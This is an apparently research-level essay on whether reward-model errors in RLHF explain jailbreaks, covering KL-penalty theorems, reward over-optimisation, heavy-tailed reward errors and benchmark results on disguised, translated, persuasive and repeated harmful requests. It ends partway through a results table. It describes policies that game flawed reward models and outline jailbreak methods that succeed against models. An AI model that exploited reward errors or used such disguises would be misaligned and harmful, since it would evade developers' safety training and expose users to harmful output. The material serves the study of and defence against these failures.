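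A larger $\beta$ would help with the rare style, which needs a score of 14.1 at $\beta = 1$. But at that $\beta$ the policy would give ordinary harmful answers 27% of the time, even though the reward model scores those correctly. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a similar drawback in experiments where an automatic checker grades the answers. In one setting, raising $\beta$ to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821, because the penalty preserved the base model's mix of right and wrong answers among those the checker accepts.

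### The theorems with a penalty

Lukas Fluri and colleagues prove a positive and a negative result for training with a penalty. The positive result is that the trained policy has lower regret than the reference policy if the expected error in the learned reward is small enough. It assumes that the data give every response to every prompt nonzero probability, and that the reference policy is not already optimal for the true reward with the penalty.

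This guarantee is modest when the reference policy complies with half of all harmful requests, and it still requires the error to be tiny. In the example, an expected error of 0.0000023, all of it on the rare style, is enough to bring the trained policy's regret back up to the reference policy's 0.5. Without the penalty, an error of 0.000001 would be enough to make the policy comply every time. The error needed to cause failure is therefore only about 2.3 times as large with the penalty as without it.

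The negative result concerns a fixed penalty weight and a policy that always gives the worst possible response. The data are unsafe at error $\varepsilon$ if they give these responses a total probability of at most $\varepsilon/(1+C)$, where $C$ is a finite constant that depends on the penalty and the level of regret, among other things. The proof is the same as without a penalty, except that the reward model has to score the bad responses high enough to outweigh the penalty.

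In the example, a regret of 0.99 requires a score of 2.77. If the developers accept an expected error of 0.001, their data are unsafe whenever less than 0.036% of the responses are in the rare style. With 2,800 equally rare styles, no data distribution would be safe.

Another theorem covers RLHF more directly. It measures the reward model's error by its predictions of labelers' choices and assumes the responses come from the reference policy. The data are unsafe if every prompt has some bad response that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give, and changing the mix of prompts does not make them safe. Fluri and colleagues expect real language models to meet this condition because these models put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of the possible responses.

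### Bounded rewards

Other theoretical work is more favourable to the penalty. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) and *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) require the data to cover only policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy, rather than all policies. This weaker condition is enough because the penalty keeps the trained policy inside that region.

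The region can still be large. *Sharp Analysis* sets the region's radius at $2B/\beta$, where $B$ is the largest possible reward. With $B = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the radius is 20 nats (units of KL divergence computed with natural logarithms). A policy that always answers in the rare style is $\ln 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 13.8$ nats from the reference policy, which is inside the region, so the data would still have to cover it.

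*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) also shows that RLHF can work without full coverage if the learned reward stays within fixed bounds. Its guarantee fails if the reward model can give an uncovered response an unlimited score, which the paper considers unrealistic for a neural network. But in the example a score of 2.8 is enough to cause the failure, so it matters how tight the bounds are. If developers clip every reward to between 0 and 1 and the refusal scores 1, the rare style can at most match that score, and the policy uses it about twice in a million responses. Clipping helps less if the refusal scores well below 1, because a harmful answer can then score higher.

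*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes another kind of bound, replacing the raw score with the predicted chance that a labeler would prefer the response to a reference response. If the reference is the refusal, refusing gets a reward of 0.5 and no response can get more than 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, even an infinite raw score would then bring the rare style to only 0.03% of responses.

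This bound also shrinks the reward differences that the reward model gets right. Ordinary harmful answers now get a reward of 0.27, and the policy gives them 9% of the time. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.02 would almost eliminate them, but the rare style, with its raw score of 2.8, would dominate the policy's answers again.

### Over-optimisation in experiments

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic study of how far developers can optimise a policy against an imperfect reward model. The researchers used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They had it label 100,000 comparisons, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. As they optimised a policy against a proxy, the policy's gold score first rose and then fell.

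For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula $d(a - b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. According to this formula, the gain in gold score falls back to zero when the KL divergence reaches 7.4 times its value at the score's peak. Larger proxies and more data made the decline less severe.

The KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, policies trained with the penalty got higher proxy scores than those trained without it, but their gold scores were no better. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. The decline also occurs in DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula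 fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

The question of how much divergence a given amount of data can support remained open until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, and $p$ is the share of all responses relevant to a given prompt. With ten times as many comparisons, the permitted divergence rises by only about 2.3 nats. A law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons.

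All these curves describe averages, so a failure on harmful requests might not show up in them. If one prompt in a thousand is a harmful request and the policy switches to the rare style on all of these, the average divergence rises by only 0.014 nats. The best-of-$n$ tests of Gao and colleagues went up to about 10 nats. They acknowledge that a small, well-targeted change can substantially alter a policy's behaviour while adding little KL divergence. A fixed $\beta$ protects better than a cap on the average divergence, because the extra reward on each prompt then has to exceed the penalty for divergence on that same prompt.

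### Heavy-tailed errors

A fixed $\beta$ can keep the policy from exploiting errors of size $x$ only if they are rarer than roughly $e^{-x/\beta}$ under the reference policy. No $\beta$ is large enough if the error $X$ is heavy-tailed, which means that $e^{tx}P(X > x)$ grows without limit for every positive $t$. The probability of very large errors then falls more slowly than any exponential.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high average learned reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. The construction picks a high threshold $t$ and raises the total probability of responses that score above it to $c/t$, for a constant $c$. The average learned reward rises by at least about $c$, but the divergence is at most about $(c/t)\log(1/P(X>t))$, where $X$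 is the learned reward of a response sampled from the reference policy, and this bound goes to zero as $t$ grows.

For instance, suppose the chance of a score above $x$ is $1/x^3$, and set $t = 10{,}000$ and $c = 1$. The policy produces an extreme response once in 10,000 tries. Its average learned reward rises by 1.5, and its divergence is under 0.002 nats. If the chance were $e^{-x}$ instead, the same construction would raise the average reward by 1, and the divergence would be 1 nat.

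This policy behaves like the reference policy in 9,999 cases out of 10,000, so its true reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A model that complied with half of all harmful requests before training would still comply with about half afterward, even though its learned reward would be high and its KL divergence low.

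Kwa and colleagues also prove a reassuring theorem for light-tailed errors. If the errors are independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without limit. But they concede that real reward models seem to violate the independence assumption. The misjudged style violates it too, since the error affects one kind of harmful answer and no refusals. The error in the example is also modest, so a reward model with light-tailed errors could still make it.

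In a 2026 reply, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which penalizes the occasional use of very unlikely responses more heavily. A policy that uses the rare style 1% of the time has a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats from the reference policy, but a Rényi divergence of order 2 of about 4.6 nats. Zhang and colleagues prove that the Rényi penalty keeps the learned reward finite under heavy tails. In their experiments, it also kept the learned reward closer to the gold reward than the KL penalty did. However, it would not fix the example, because both divergences are 13.8 nats if the policy switches to the rare style completely. At $\beta = 0.1$, a score of 2.8 still outweighs the resulting penalty of 1.38.

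### Do real reward models make errors this large?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were close to a normal distribution, which has light tails. They then searched for text that Starling would score as high as possible, using the kind of algorithm attackers use to find adversarial strings. The best string scored about 2.6 points above the chat model's average, but its log-probability was around −1,340. With a KL penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$, it would have had to score about 134 points above that average to be worth adopting.

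The string failed because it was too improbable. If a reward model scored a harmful answer 2.6 points above a refusal, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ would favour the harmful answer even if the reference policy were 100 billion times less likely to give it than the refusal. The search did not target fluent text or harmful answers, so it does not show whether reward models make such errors on responses that a policy might actually produce.

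In practice $\beta$ can be far below 0.1. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) set it at 0.0001 in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. With a weight that low, even a string with a log-probability of −1,340 would need a reward advantage of only 0.13 points, although this comparison is loose because reward models differ in scale. Training would still not exploit such a string, because it would never sample it. It would sample a one-in-a-million style about once in every million responses to the request, so an error on that style could also go unexploited for a long time. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

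Some evidence suggests that correcting the reward works better than restraining the policy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that policies trained without a KL penalty exploited an ordinary reward model, but did not exploit it after further training had made it pessimistic.

### New comparisons from the trained policy

Developers can also correct the reward model after seeing what the policy has learned. In iterated RLHF, they sample responses from the trained policy, have people compare them, retrain the reward model and repeat. This should work well in the example, because a style that was one in a million now makes up 99% of the responses.

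What developers can learn from the pairs depends on which policy generates the responses. If both responses come from the trained policy, about 98% of the pairs compare the rare style with itself, so developers can't use them to learn whether refusing is better. If one response in each pair comes from the reference policy, about half of the pairs compare the rare style with a refusal.

Gao and colleagues extended their formula to predict the benefit of multiple rounds, assuming that the constants stay the same from round to round. If $k$ rounds cover the same total distance $d$, the final gold score increases by $b\,d\log k$, so each additional round helps less than the one before.

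Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, much smaller reward models and a 7-billion-parameter labeler model. Over-optimisation generally decreased from round to round, but for most methods the gains tapered off after the third, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained with every design. Keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones.

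Retraining the reward model can also make its errors worse. In iterated RLHF, the policy's responses determine the reward model's next training data. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) show in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that a policy that exploits an error can therefore reinforce it. They call this alignment collapse. In their small simulations, it was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward, and a larger reward model often did much better.

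Gauthier and colleagues propose a remedy that gives less credit to responses the reward model currently overrates. Developers don't know the true reward, so one version estimates the overrating from how a response's score changes between successive reward models. They tested the remedy on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using questions about truthfulness. Excluding ties, a judge preferred this version's answers to those of standard iterated RLHF 55% of the time. The figure was 63% when the correction used the simulated labeler's true preferences. They retrained only the last layer of the reward model, which may have made collapse more likely than it would be at a large developer.

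Iterated RLHF can correct only the errors that appear in the policy's responses to the prompts developers sample. If they never sample a particular disguise for the email request, labelers never see the policy's response to it, and the reward model can keep misjudging that response through every round.

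## Do the theorems describe what an attacker does?

Developers have patched jailbreaks for years, but new ones keep appearing. Lukas Fluri and colleagues offer their theorems as a "potential explanation". No dataset covers every style of harmful answer, so even after developers collect comparisons for one style that a reward model misjudges, the model can still be wrong about others.

This argument doesn't assume careless labelers or a faulty optimiser, so it could explain a problem that persists when labeling and optimisation improve. But Fluri and colleagues claim only "weak evidence" that current methods are not mature enough for high-stakes use, and they leave open how many of the errors seen in practice come from the worst-case failures they analyse. Whether this argument explains jailbreaks depends partly on whether the bad policies in the theorems behave like a jailbroken model.

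### Average regret and chosen prompts

An attacker chooses a prompt because it works. Regret is an average over the prompts that ordinary users send. Suppose that the gap in true reward between the best and the worst response is the same for every prompt. The regret of a chatbot's policy is then

$$\mathrm{Reg}_R(\pi) = \sum_x \mu(x)\,\mathrm{reg}_x(\pi),$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the share of ordinary prompts that are $x$. The term $\mathrm{reg}_x(\pi)$ is 0 if the policy always gives the best response to $x$ and 1 if it always gives the worst.

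If one prompt in 1,000 is a harmful request, and one harmful request in 1,000 comes in a particular disguise, then a policy that complies with every disguised request and does everything else perfectly has a regret of 0.000001. This policy is excellent by the standard of the theorems, but an attacker who knows the disguise succeeds every time.

Conversely, a policy with a regret of 0.01 must do badly on at least 1% of ordinary prompts, so ordinary users see the failure when regret is high. Fluri and colleagues' chatbot example concerns unsafe requests that the developers expected and trained on. If the reward model overrates answers with a cat emoji in place of every space, the trained policy gives such an answer to anyone who asks the email question plainly. The user has no refusal to get around, so this is not a jailbreak, and the developers would notice it the first time they tried the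 prompt.

Real models fail in a different pattern. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models that their developers had aligned with RLHF. The table gives the share of harmful prompts on two benchmarks that got a harmful response.

| Model | WildGuardTest, direct | WildGuardTest, disguised | HarmBench, direct | HarmBench, disguised |
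|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.2% | 36.5% | 7.2% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.7% | 30.3% | 16.3% | 27.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.2% | 16.9% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.3% | 23.7% | 16.3% | 25.9% |

On a third set of disguised prompts, WildJailbreak, the four models failed between 67% and 87% of the time. If training had exploited reward errors on direct requests as the theorems describe, the failure rates in the direct columns would be high too. But developers would not release a model that readily gives harmful answers, so we can't tell from released models how often training produces one.

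### Rare responses and rare prompts

The theorems require only that a prompt and response be rare in the data as a pair. If the responses come from the reference policy, the probability of a pair is $D(x,y) = \mu(x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, which can be small because the response is unusual for that prompt or because the prompt itself is unusual. These two cases have the same effect in the theorems but not in real training, because reinforcement learning uses the reward model only on the prompts that the developers supply.

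To see why, write the training objective as a sum over prompts:

$$\sum_x \mu_{\text{RL}}(x)\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[\hat R(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\mu_{\text{RL}}(x)$ is the share of reinforcement learning prompts that are $x$. If $x$ is absent, its term in the objective is zero whatever the policy does. Complying with $x$ and refusing it then give the same objective value, and the formula for the optimal policy doesn't apply. Training would produce the same policy whether the reward model scored a refusal 10 points above compliance on that prompt or 10 points below.

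| Gap in the data | Does training use the reward there? | Direct effect of a reward error |
|---|---|---|
| Rare response to a common prompt | Only if the policy happens to generate that response | The model may give the bad response to ordinary users |
| Prompt in reinforcement learning but rare in the comparisons | Yes | The model may comply with that prompt |
| Prompt absent from reinforcement learning | No | None |

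The theory fits jailbreaks best in the middle row. Some developers now train on disguised prompts written by automated attackers. If the reward model was trained on few comparisons for such prompts, it may reward compliance with one of them, and training will then teach the language model to comply.

The bottom row probably covers many more disguises. Liu and colleagues sampled 26,000 prompts for their reinforcement learning. A disguise that appears in one prompt in a million has a 97% chance of never appearing in a run of that size. Large developers presumably use more prompts, but attackers can also invent disguises after training ends.

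When a prompt was absent from training, the model's behaviour depends on how it generalises from the prompts it did see. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) pointed out that a policy can do badly in deployment even if every reward it received in training was correct. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies a similar idea to safety, arguing that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing refusal patterns more probable and that this is unlikely to carry over to attacks outside the training data. The paper extrapolates from research on mathematical and other reasoning, where reinforcement learning seems to redistribute abilities the base model already had.

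Liu and colleagues have more direct evidence. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-14B on a fixed set of prompts and another against an attacker that learned alongside it. The copy with fixed prompts quickly became almost perfectly harmless on its training prompts, but it still failed on 51% of the WildJailbreak prompts. The copy trained against the attacker failed on 27%, and the original model on 74%. The same judge supplied the rewards for both copies, so the difference between them comes from the prompts they trained on.

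Reward errors can still indirectly affect responses to prompts that were absent from training. The same weights produce every response, so what the model learns on one prompt changes its behaviour on others. Suppose the reward model over-rewards staying in character during role-play. The policy might learn to stay in character from harmless stories, then do the same when a harmful request is framed as a story. This is a plausible way for reward error to cause jailbreaks, but the theorems don't cover it because they treat the policy's choice on each prompt separately.

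An attacker can also ask for a response style that the model would otherwise rarely use. The instruction "Answer with a cat emoji in place of every space" makes that format very probable, so the prompt is rare instead of the response. Whether the model then complies depends on whether its training to refuse generalizes to prompts with that instruction. The reward model may misjudge the style, but it is not used after training.

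### Regret over the attacker's prompts

The mismatch between average regret and chosen prompts is easy to repair on paper. Let $A$ be the set of prompts that an attacker could send, and replace the average with the worst case:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_A(\pi) = \max_{x\in A}\mathrm{reg}_x(\pi).$$

The policy that complied with one disguise in the earlier example now has a regret of 1.

Under this definition, Fluri and colleagues' counting argument still works if disguises replace answer styles. With 1,000 disguises for the email request, no dataset is safe at an expected error of 0.001. One misjudged disguise is enough to count as a failure, whereas average regret becomes high only if the policy fails on a substantial share of ordinary use.

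The repair assumes that the policy is optimal for the learned reward on every prompt in $A$. Ordinary reinforcement learning is far from meeting this assumption because it never samples most of the disguises an attacker could try. The assumption becomes more reasonable only if the attacker takes part in training.

Liu and colleagues model this as a game. The attacker picks how often to send each prompt, written $\alpha(x)$, and tries to make the average reward as low as possible. The defender picks the policy $\pi$ and tries to make it as high as possible:

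$$\min_{\alpha}\max_{\pi}\;\sum_x \alpha(x)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[\hat R(x,y)\big].$$

The reward model $\hat R$ gives $-1$ to an unsafe response and zero or more to a safe one, and a plain refusal always counts as safe. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the defender is safe on every prompt. Suppose the defender gave an unsafe response to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time, giving the defender a reward of $-1$, so at equilibrium the defender's expected reward must be at most $-1$. But the defender could get at least zero by refusing every prompt, so it would gain by changing strategy, which contradicts equilibrium.

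This proof assumes the defender gives one fixed response to each prompt. If responses vary, the proof guarantees only that the average reward on each prompt is not negative. For example, a defender could give a good response with reward 1 nine times in ten and a harmful response with reward $-1$ one time in ten, for an average of 0.8. An attacker who sends the same prompt ten times would still get at least one harmful response 65% of the time.

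Wen, He and colleagues (2026) close this gap in *MAGIC* with a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender's policy is the best possible reply to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If a safe fallback such as refusal is always available, a best reply never includes a response with a negative reward. They concede that computing this equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for large language models, so they approximate it by training the attacker and the defender in turn.

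Both results define a safe response by the score it receives. If a game like this reached the stricter equilibrium, the only jailbreaks left would be responses that the reward model wrongly scored as safe, so reward error would explain all of them. But Liu and colleagues say that their theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training will reach one. When a model still fails on 27% of disguised prompts after such training, the cause could be the judge's mistakes, incomplete training, or both.

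### Attacks that transfer between models

Attackers often develop a jailbreak on one model and use it on another. In *SoK* (2026), a systematic comparison of jailbreak methods, the attack that transferred best had an average success rate of about 43% on other models.

The theorems give no reason to expect jailbreaks to transfer between models. They show that some bad reward model can pass the accuracy test, but not which one. If two developers' reward models each misjudged one style out of 1,000 at random, the chance that they misjudged the same style would be one in 1,000. Transfer requires shared errors. Shared errors are quite possible, since developers collect similar comparisons and build reward models from similar base models, but they are an extra assumption that the theorems don't supply.

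To find what the vulnerable models have in common, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 33 jailbreak strategies on 313 harmful requests against 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with ten responses to each prompt. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represents text internally, by checking how often both models place the same harmless prompts close together. In every highly similar pair, a jailbreak's strength on one model was a good predictor of its success on the other, though some dissimilar pairs shared vulnerabilities too.

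They then deliberately changed how similar the models' representations were. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained a student model on a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixed with the student's own refusals of harmful ones. The training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests. The student's representations moved closer to the teacher's, and jailbreaks that worked strongly on the student became more effective against the teacher.

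This step involved no reward model, so reward error is not needed to explain why the student and teacher came to share weaknesses. However, the teacher's harmless answers came from a policy that its developers had already trained on human preferences, so they could carry some trace of that policy's reward. The transfer measure also covers only jailbreaks that work strongly on the student, so part of the increase could come from a change in which jailbreaks qualify. Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent their input, not just a failure of safety training to generalise.

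In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), jailbreaks that act directly on a model's internal vectors did not seem to work on other models, even those with vectors of the same length, although jailbreaks written as text are known to transfer. These findings are compatible because prompts that are similar to each other in one model can also be similar in another that represents them with different coordinates, so the two models' vectors are not interchangeable.

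Reward errors are therefore consistent with jailbreaks transferring between models, but they don't predict it. Using them to explain transfer would require evidence that separately trained reward models misjudge the same prompts.

### Success after repeated attempts

Some attackers just repeat their request without disguising it. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests in their original wording to Llama 2-7B-Chat, an open model from 2023. With one response per request, a judge model that checks for specific and convincing answers counted no successes. With 100 responses per request at an ordinary sampling temperature, it counted at least one success for half the requests. An informal manual check put the figure at about 42%.

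Based on this, Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that safety training suppresses harmful answers without excluding them. However, some responses were incoherent text that contained words from the request, and a judge assessing 100 responses has many chances to make a mistake.

A correct reward model would also produce this pattern. Under the RLHF formula, if the reference policy complies half the time and refusal scores $5\beta$ higher than compliance, the trained policy complies 0.67% of the time. A single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 100 independent attempts have a 49% chance of succeeding at least once. If an exploited reward error were large enough to far outweigh the KL penalty, the model would give the harmful answer on nearly every attempt, and the attacker would not need to repeat the request.

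If every request had the same chance $p$ of a successful attack per attempt, the failure rate after $k$ attempts would be $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) starts from the finding that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls only as a power of $k$. This quantity is close to the failure rate once most attacks succeed. A wide spread in vulnerability between requests can produce this slower fall. For example, if the chances of success were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after $k$ attempts would be $1/(k+1)$.

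Another of Nguyen and colleagues' tests is also consistent with some requests being more vulnerable than others. When they raised the number of responses per request from one to five in a fictional-scenario attack on Vicuna, another small open model, success rose from 32% to 66%. If every request had been equally vulnerable, at least one of five independent attempts would have succeeded about 85% of the time.

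The spread could come from uneven rewards, because the formula turns modest differences in reward into large differences in probability. A gap of $5\beta$ gives a compliance rate of 0.67%, while a gap of $10\beta$ gives 0.0045%. A reward model that ranks refusal first on every request can therefore leave some requests about 150 times more vulnerable than others. Reward error could explain the spread, but so could differences in the reference policy.

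*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) represents an attack as a push toward clusters of unsafe responses. The attack's failure rate falls as a power of the number of samples when the push is weak, and exponentially when it is strong. Experiments on open models qualitatively matched this result.

### Disguises that keep the meaning

A reader would think a disguised request and its direct version deserve the same refusal, but the reward model's training does not enforce this. Labelers compare two responses to the same prompt, so no term in the training loss links the reward gap on the disguised prompt to the gap on the direct one. Under the theory, a reward model can therefore favour refusal on one and compliance on the other.

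The claim that jailbreaks exploit rare coverage in the reward data is too vague to predict which disguises will work. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-2-7B, a small model, gave harmful content after safety fine-tuning in response to 44% of direct requests but only 3% of encoded or encrypted ones. If rare coverage alone explained jailbreaks, the stranger requests should have worked more often. They probably failed because a model this small can't decode them. A disguise has to be unfamiliar enough to avoid a refusal but familiar enough for the model to understand, and the coverage of the reward data affects only the first condition.

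Translation shows the same two conditions, since it removed the refusal but usually did not produce the harmful answer. Nguyen and colleagues translated their 50 requests into four languages that are rare in training data and tried them on three small models. When they counted every response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, translation worked in 144 of 150 cases, but the stricter judge accepted only 4. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 responses they reviewed just translated the request back into English.

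Persuasive rewording in English worked better. By the strict judge, it succeeded on 22% of requests to Llama 2, 36% to Qwen3-8B and all 50 to Vicuna. Single direct requests succeeded 0%, 0% and 24% of the time. The attack had five attempts per request, so some of the gain may come from repetition. Persuasive English is also a poor example of a coverage gap, since ordinary users often write it. Persuasive harmful requests may be rare, but then the gap is in the prompts, and the result depends on whether the developers used such prompts in reinforcement learning.

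### Models with no separate reward model

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for safety with supervised training, in which a model only imitates good responses. The model failed on 44% of direct requests and 50% of requests in other languages. When they also trained it on worked reasoning, these failure rates fell to 14% and 8%. Reward error can't explain the failures in either model, because neither learned from a reward during this training.

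These figures are better evidence that the models are unsafe than that they were jailbroken. Most disguised requests succeeded less often than direct ones, and when a model answers a direct request, there is no refusal to bypass. But average rates can hide individual requests that the model refuses when they are direct but answers when they are disguised.

Their model trained with DPO failed on 6.6% of direct requests, 5.8% of requests in altered writing styles and 1.5% of those that used persuasion. DPO has no separate reward model either. Its implicit reward is the log-ratio of the trained policy to the reference policy. Describing a jailbreak as an error in this implicit reward adds little, because the reward is computed from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

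The description can also be wrong. Suppose the reference policy complies with a disguised prompt 99% of the time and the DPO model complies 90% of the time. The odds of compliance have fallen from 99 to 9, so the implicit reward is higher for refusal than for compliance by $\ln 11 \approx 2.4$. This ranking is correct, but the attacker still succeeds 90% of the time.

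## Are real reward models wrong where jailbreaks succeed?

If reward errors cause jailbreaks, the reward model should score the harmful answer to a disguised prompt above the refusal, or only slightly below it. Researchers can check this on any reward model with public weights by scoring a refusal and a harmful answer to each of several disguised prompts, then counting how often the refusal scores higher. Most tests of reward models change something other than the disguise, so they show how badly scores can go wrong outside the training data, but not whether they go wrong on jailbreaks.

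### Small changes to the input

In RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, each prompt comes with a better and a worse response, and a reward model is right if it scores the better one higher. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) retested ten leading models from the RewardBench leaderboard after altering the text in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Seven of the models output a score, and the other three are language models that read both responses and name the better one.

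In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the correct solution always has its final answer in a box, and the wrong one has it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 fell from about 95% to 73%. This was the largest drop among the ten models, and one model improved by a point. The Skywork model had apparently learned to reward the box as well as the mathematics, which could not be detected on the original benchmark because only the correct answers were boxed.

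Some other changes caused more errors. Wu and colleagues added the comment "bad" after every line of a correct program and "good" after every line of a faulty one, and eight of the ten models then ranked the faulty program first more than half the time. Replacing letters with lookalike characters from other alphabets cut the Skywork model's accuracy from 90% to 59%, and paraphrasing cut it from 91% to 75%.

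In one test, Wu and colleagues encoded the prompts with a simple letter-substitution cipher, which resembles a known way of disguising harmful requests, and left the responses in plain English. The accuracy of one 8-billion-parameter model, GRM, fell from 92% to 28%, which is worse than guessing. The other nine models stayed at 60% or above. But the encoded prompts covered all of RewardBench's subjects, so this result isn't specific to harmful requests.

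Wu and colleagues report safety results separately for a reward model they trained on ordinary conversations. Averaged over all the changes, its accuracy on safety pairs fell from 84.6% to 75.3%, a smaller drop than in any other subject. But paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 11.8 points on safety pairs and only 5.0 on ordinary chat. The training data had no explicit safety examples, so a developer's reward model might do better.

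### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) looked for the largest errors they could find. They trained a language model by reinforcement learning to raise a reward model's score, with no KL penalty. They replaced each response's tokens according to a fixed scheme before scoring, so the reward model scored only meaningless text. After training on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, they generated eight responses to each of 100 new prompts and compared the responses' scores with those of GPT-5's answers.

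The attacks targeted two reward models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen. The Llama-based model had ranked first on RewardBench 2. The table gives average scores, and the gibberish row uses whichever replacement scheme scored higher.

| Text | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Optimised gibberish | 43.78 | 16.86 |
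| Share of the gibberish that beat GPT-5 | 100% | 97.9% |

A model at the top of a benchmark can therefore make enormous errors, as the theorems allow. But both reward models correctly gave low scores to random tokens, which are about as far from the training data as text can get, so lack of coverage did not by itself produce a high score. The errors appeared only after a search, and some were very narrow. In one version of the attack on the Llama-based model, the gibberish averaged over 30 points at its full length of 2,048 tokens, but about 7 when Zhang and colleagues cut it off after 1,792 tokens.

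A KL penalty would probably keep a policy from producing this text, as it would the improbable string that Kwa and colleagues found. At $\beta = 0.1$, the gibberish's 26.3-point lead over GPT-5's answers offsets the penalty for only 0.13 nats of divergence per token, and producing text this strange should require far more divergence.

The experiment did not test safety, because its 100 prompts asked for things like facts and short stories. It shows that leading reward models can make very large errors, but these errors are on unreadable responses, whereas a jailbroken assistant writes the readable instructions an attacker wants.

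### Using a reward model to find its own errors

In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) used safety data and a search that produced readable text. They started from the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and trained reward models on two sets of human comparisons, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data and BeaverTails.

They trained a policy on the comparisons with the labels reversed, so that it tended to write bad responses, and used it to find harmful responses that a reward model overrates. At each step, the search chose from this policy's most likely next tokens one that raised the reward model's score for the unfinished response while keeping the text fluent. A finished response counted as a failure if it was still bad but scored higher than the good response in the original pair. GPT-4 and Gemini judged whether the responses were still bad. They also reversed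 the method, using an ordinary policy and searching for the lowest scores, to find good responses that the reward model underrates.

The guided search clearly beat simpler methods at finding underrated good responses. Overrated bad responses, the kind of error that matters for jailbreaks, were not especially hard to find, since simpler methods such as random edits could find them too. Pathmanathan and Huang also padded responses with extra words, or capitalised, repeated or misspelt the harmful words, and these changes could also lower the reward models' accuracy.

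The reward models' accuracy was already low on ordinary inputs, before any of these changes. They matched the label on 63% of unaltered test pairs from the Anthropic data and 69% from BeaverTails. Some of the misses are probably due to disagreements between labelers, since people often differ about such comparisons.

Pathmanathan and Huang altered the responses but not the prompts, then retrained the reward models on the failures. They did not test whether disguising a request changes which response scores higher.

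### Refusals and harmful answers under jailbreak templates

The most direct evidence comes from another part of Wu and colleagues' benchmark. They took RewardBench's harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, and put each request inside each of four jailbreak templates from a public collection. The templates ask the assistant to play a character or enter a mode that has no limits. They left the two responses unchanged and counted the reward model as right if it still ranked the refusal first.

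| Reward model | Direct request | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Template 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, 3B | 91% | 96% | 90% | 89% | 91% |
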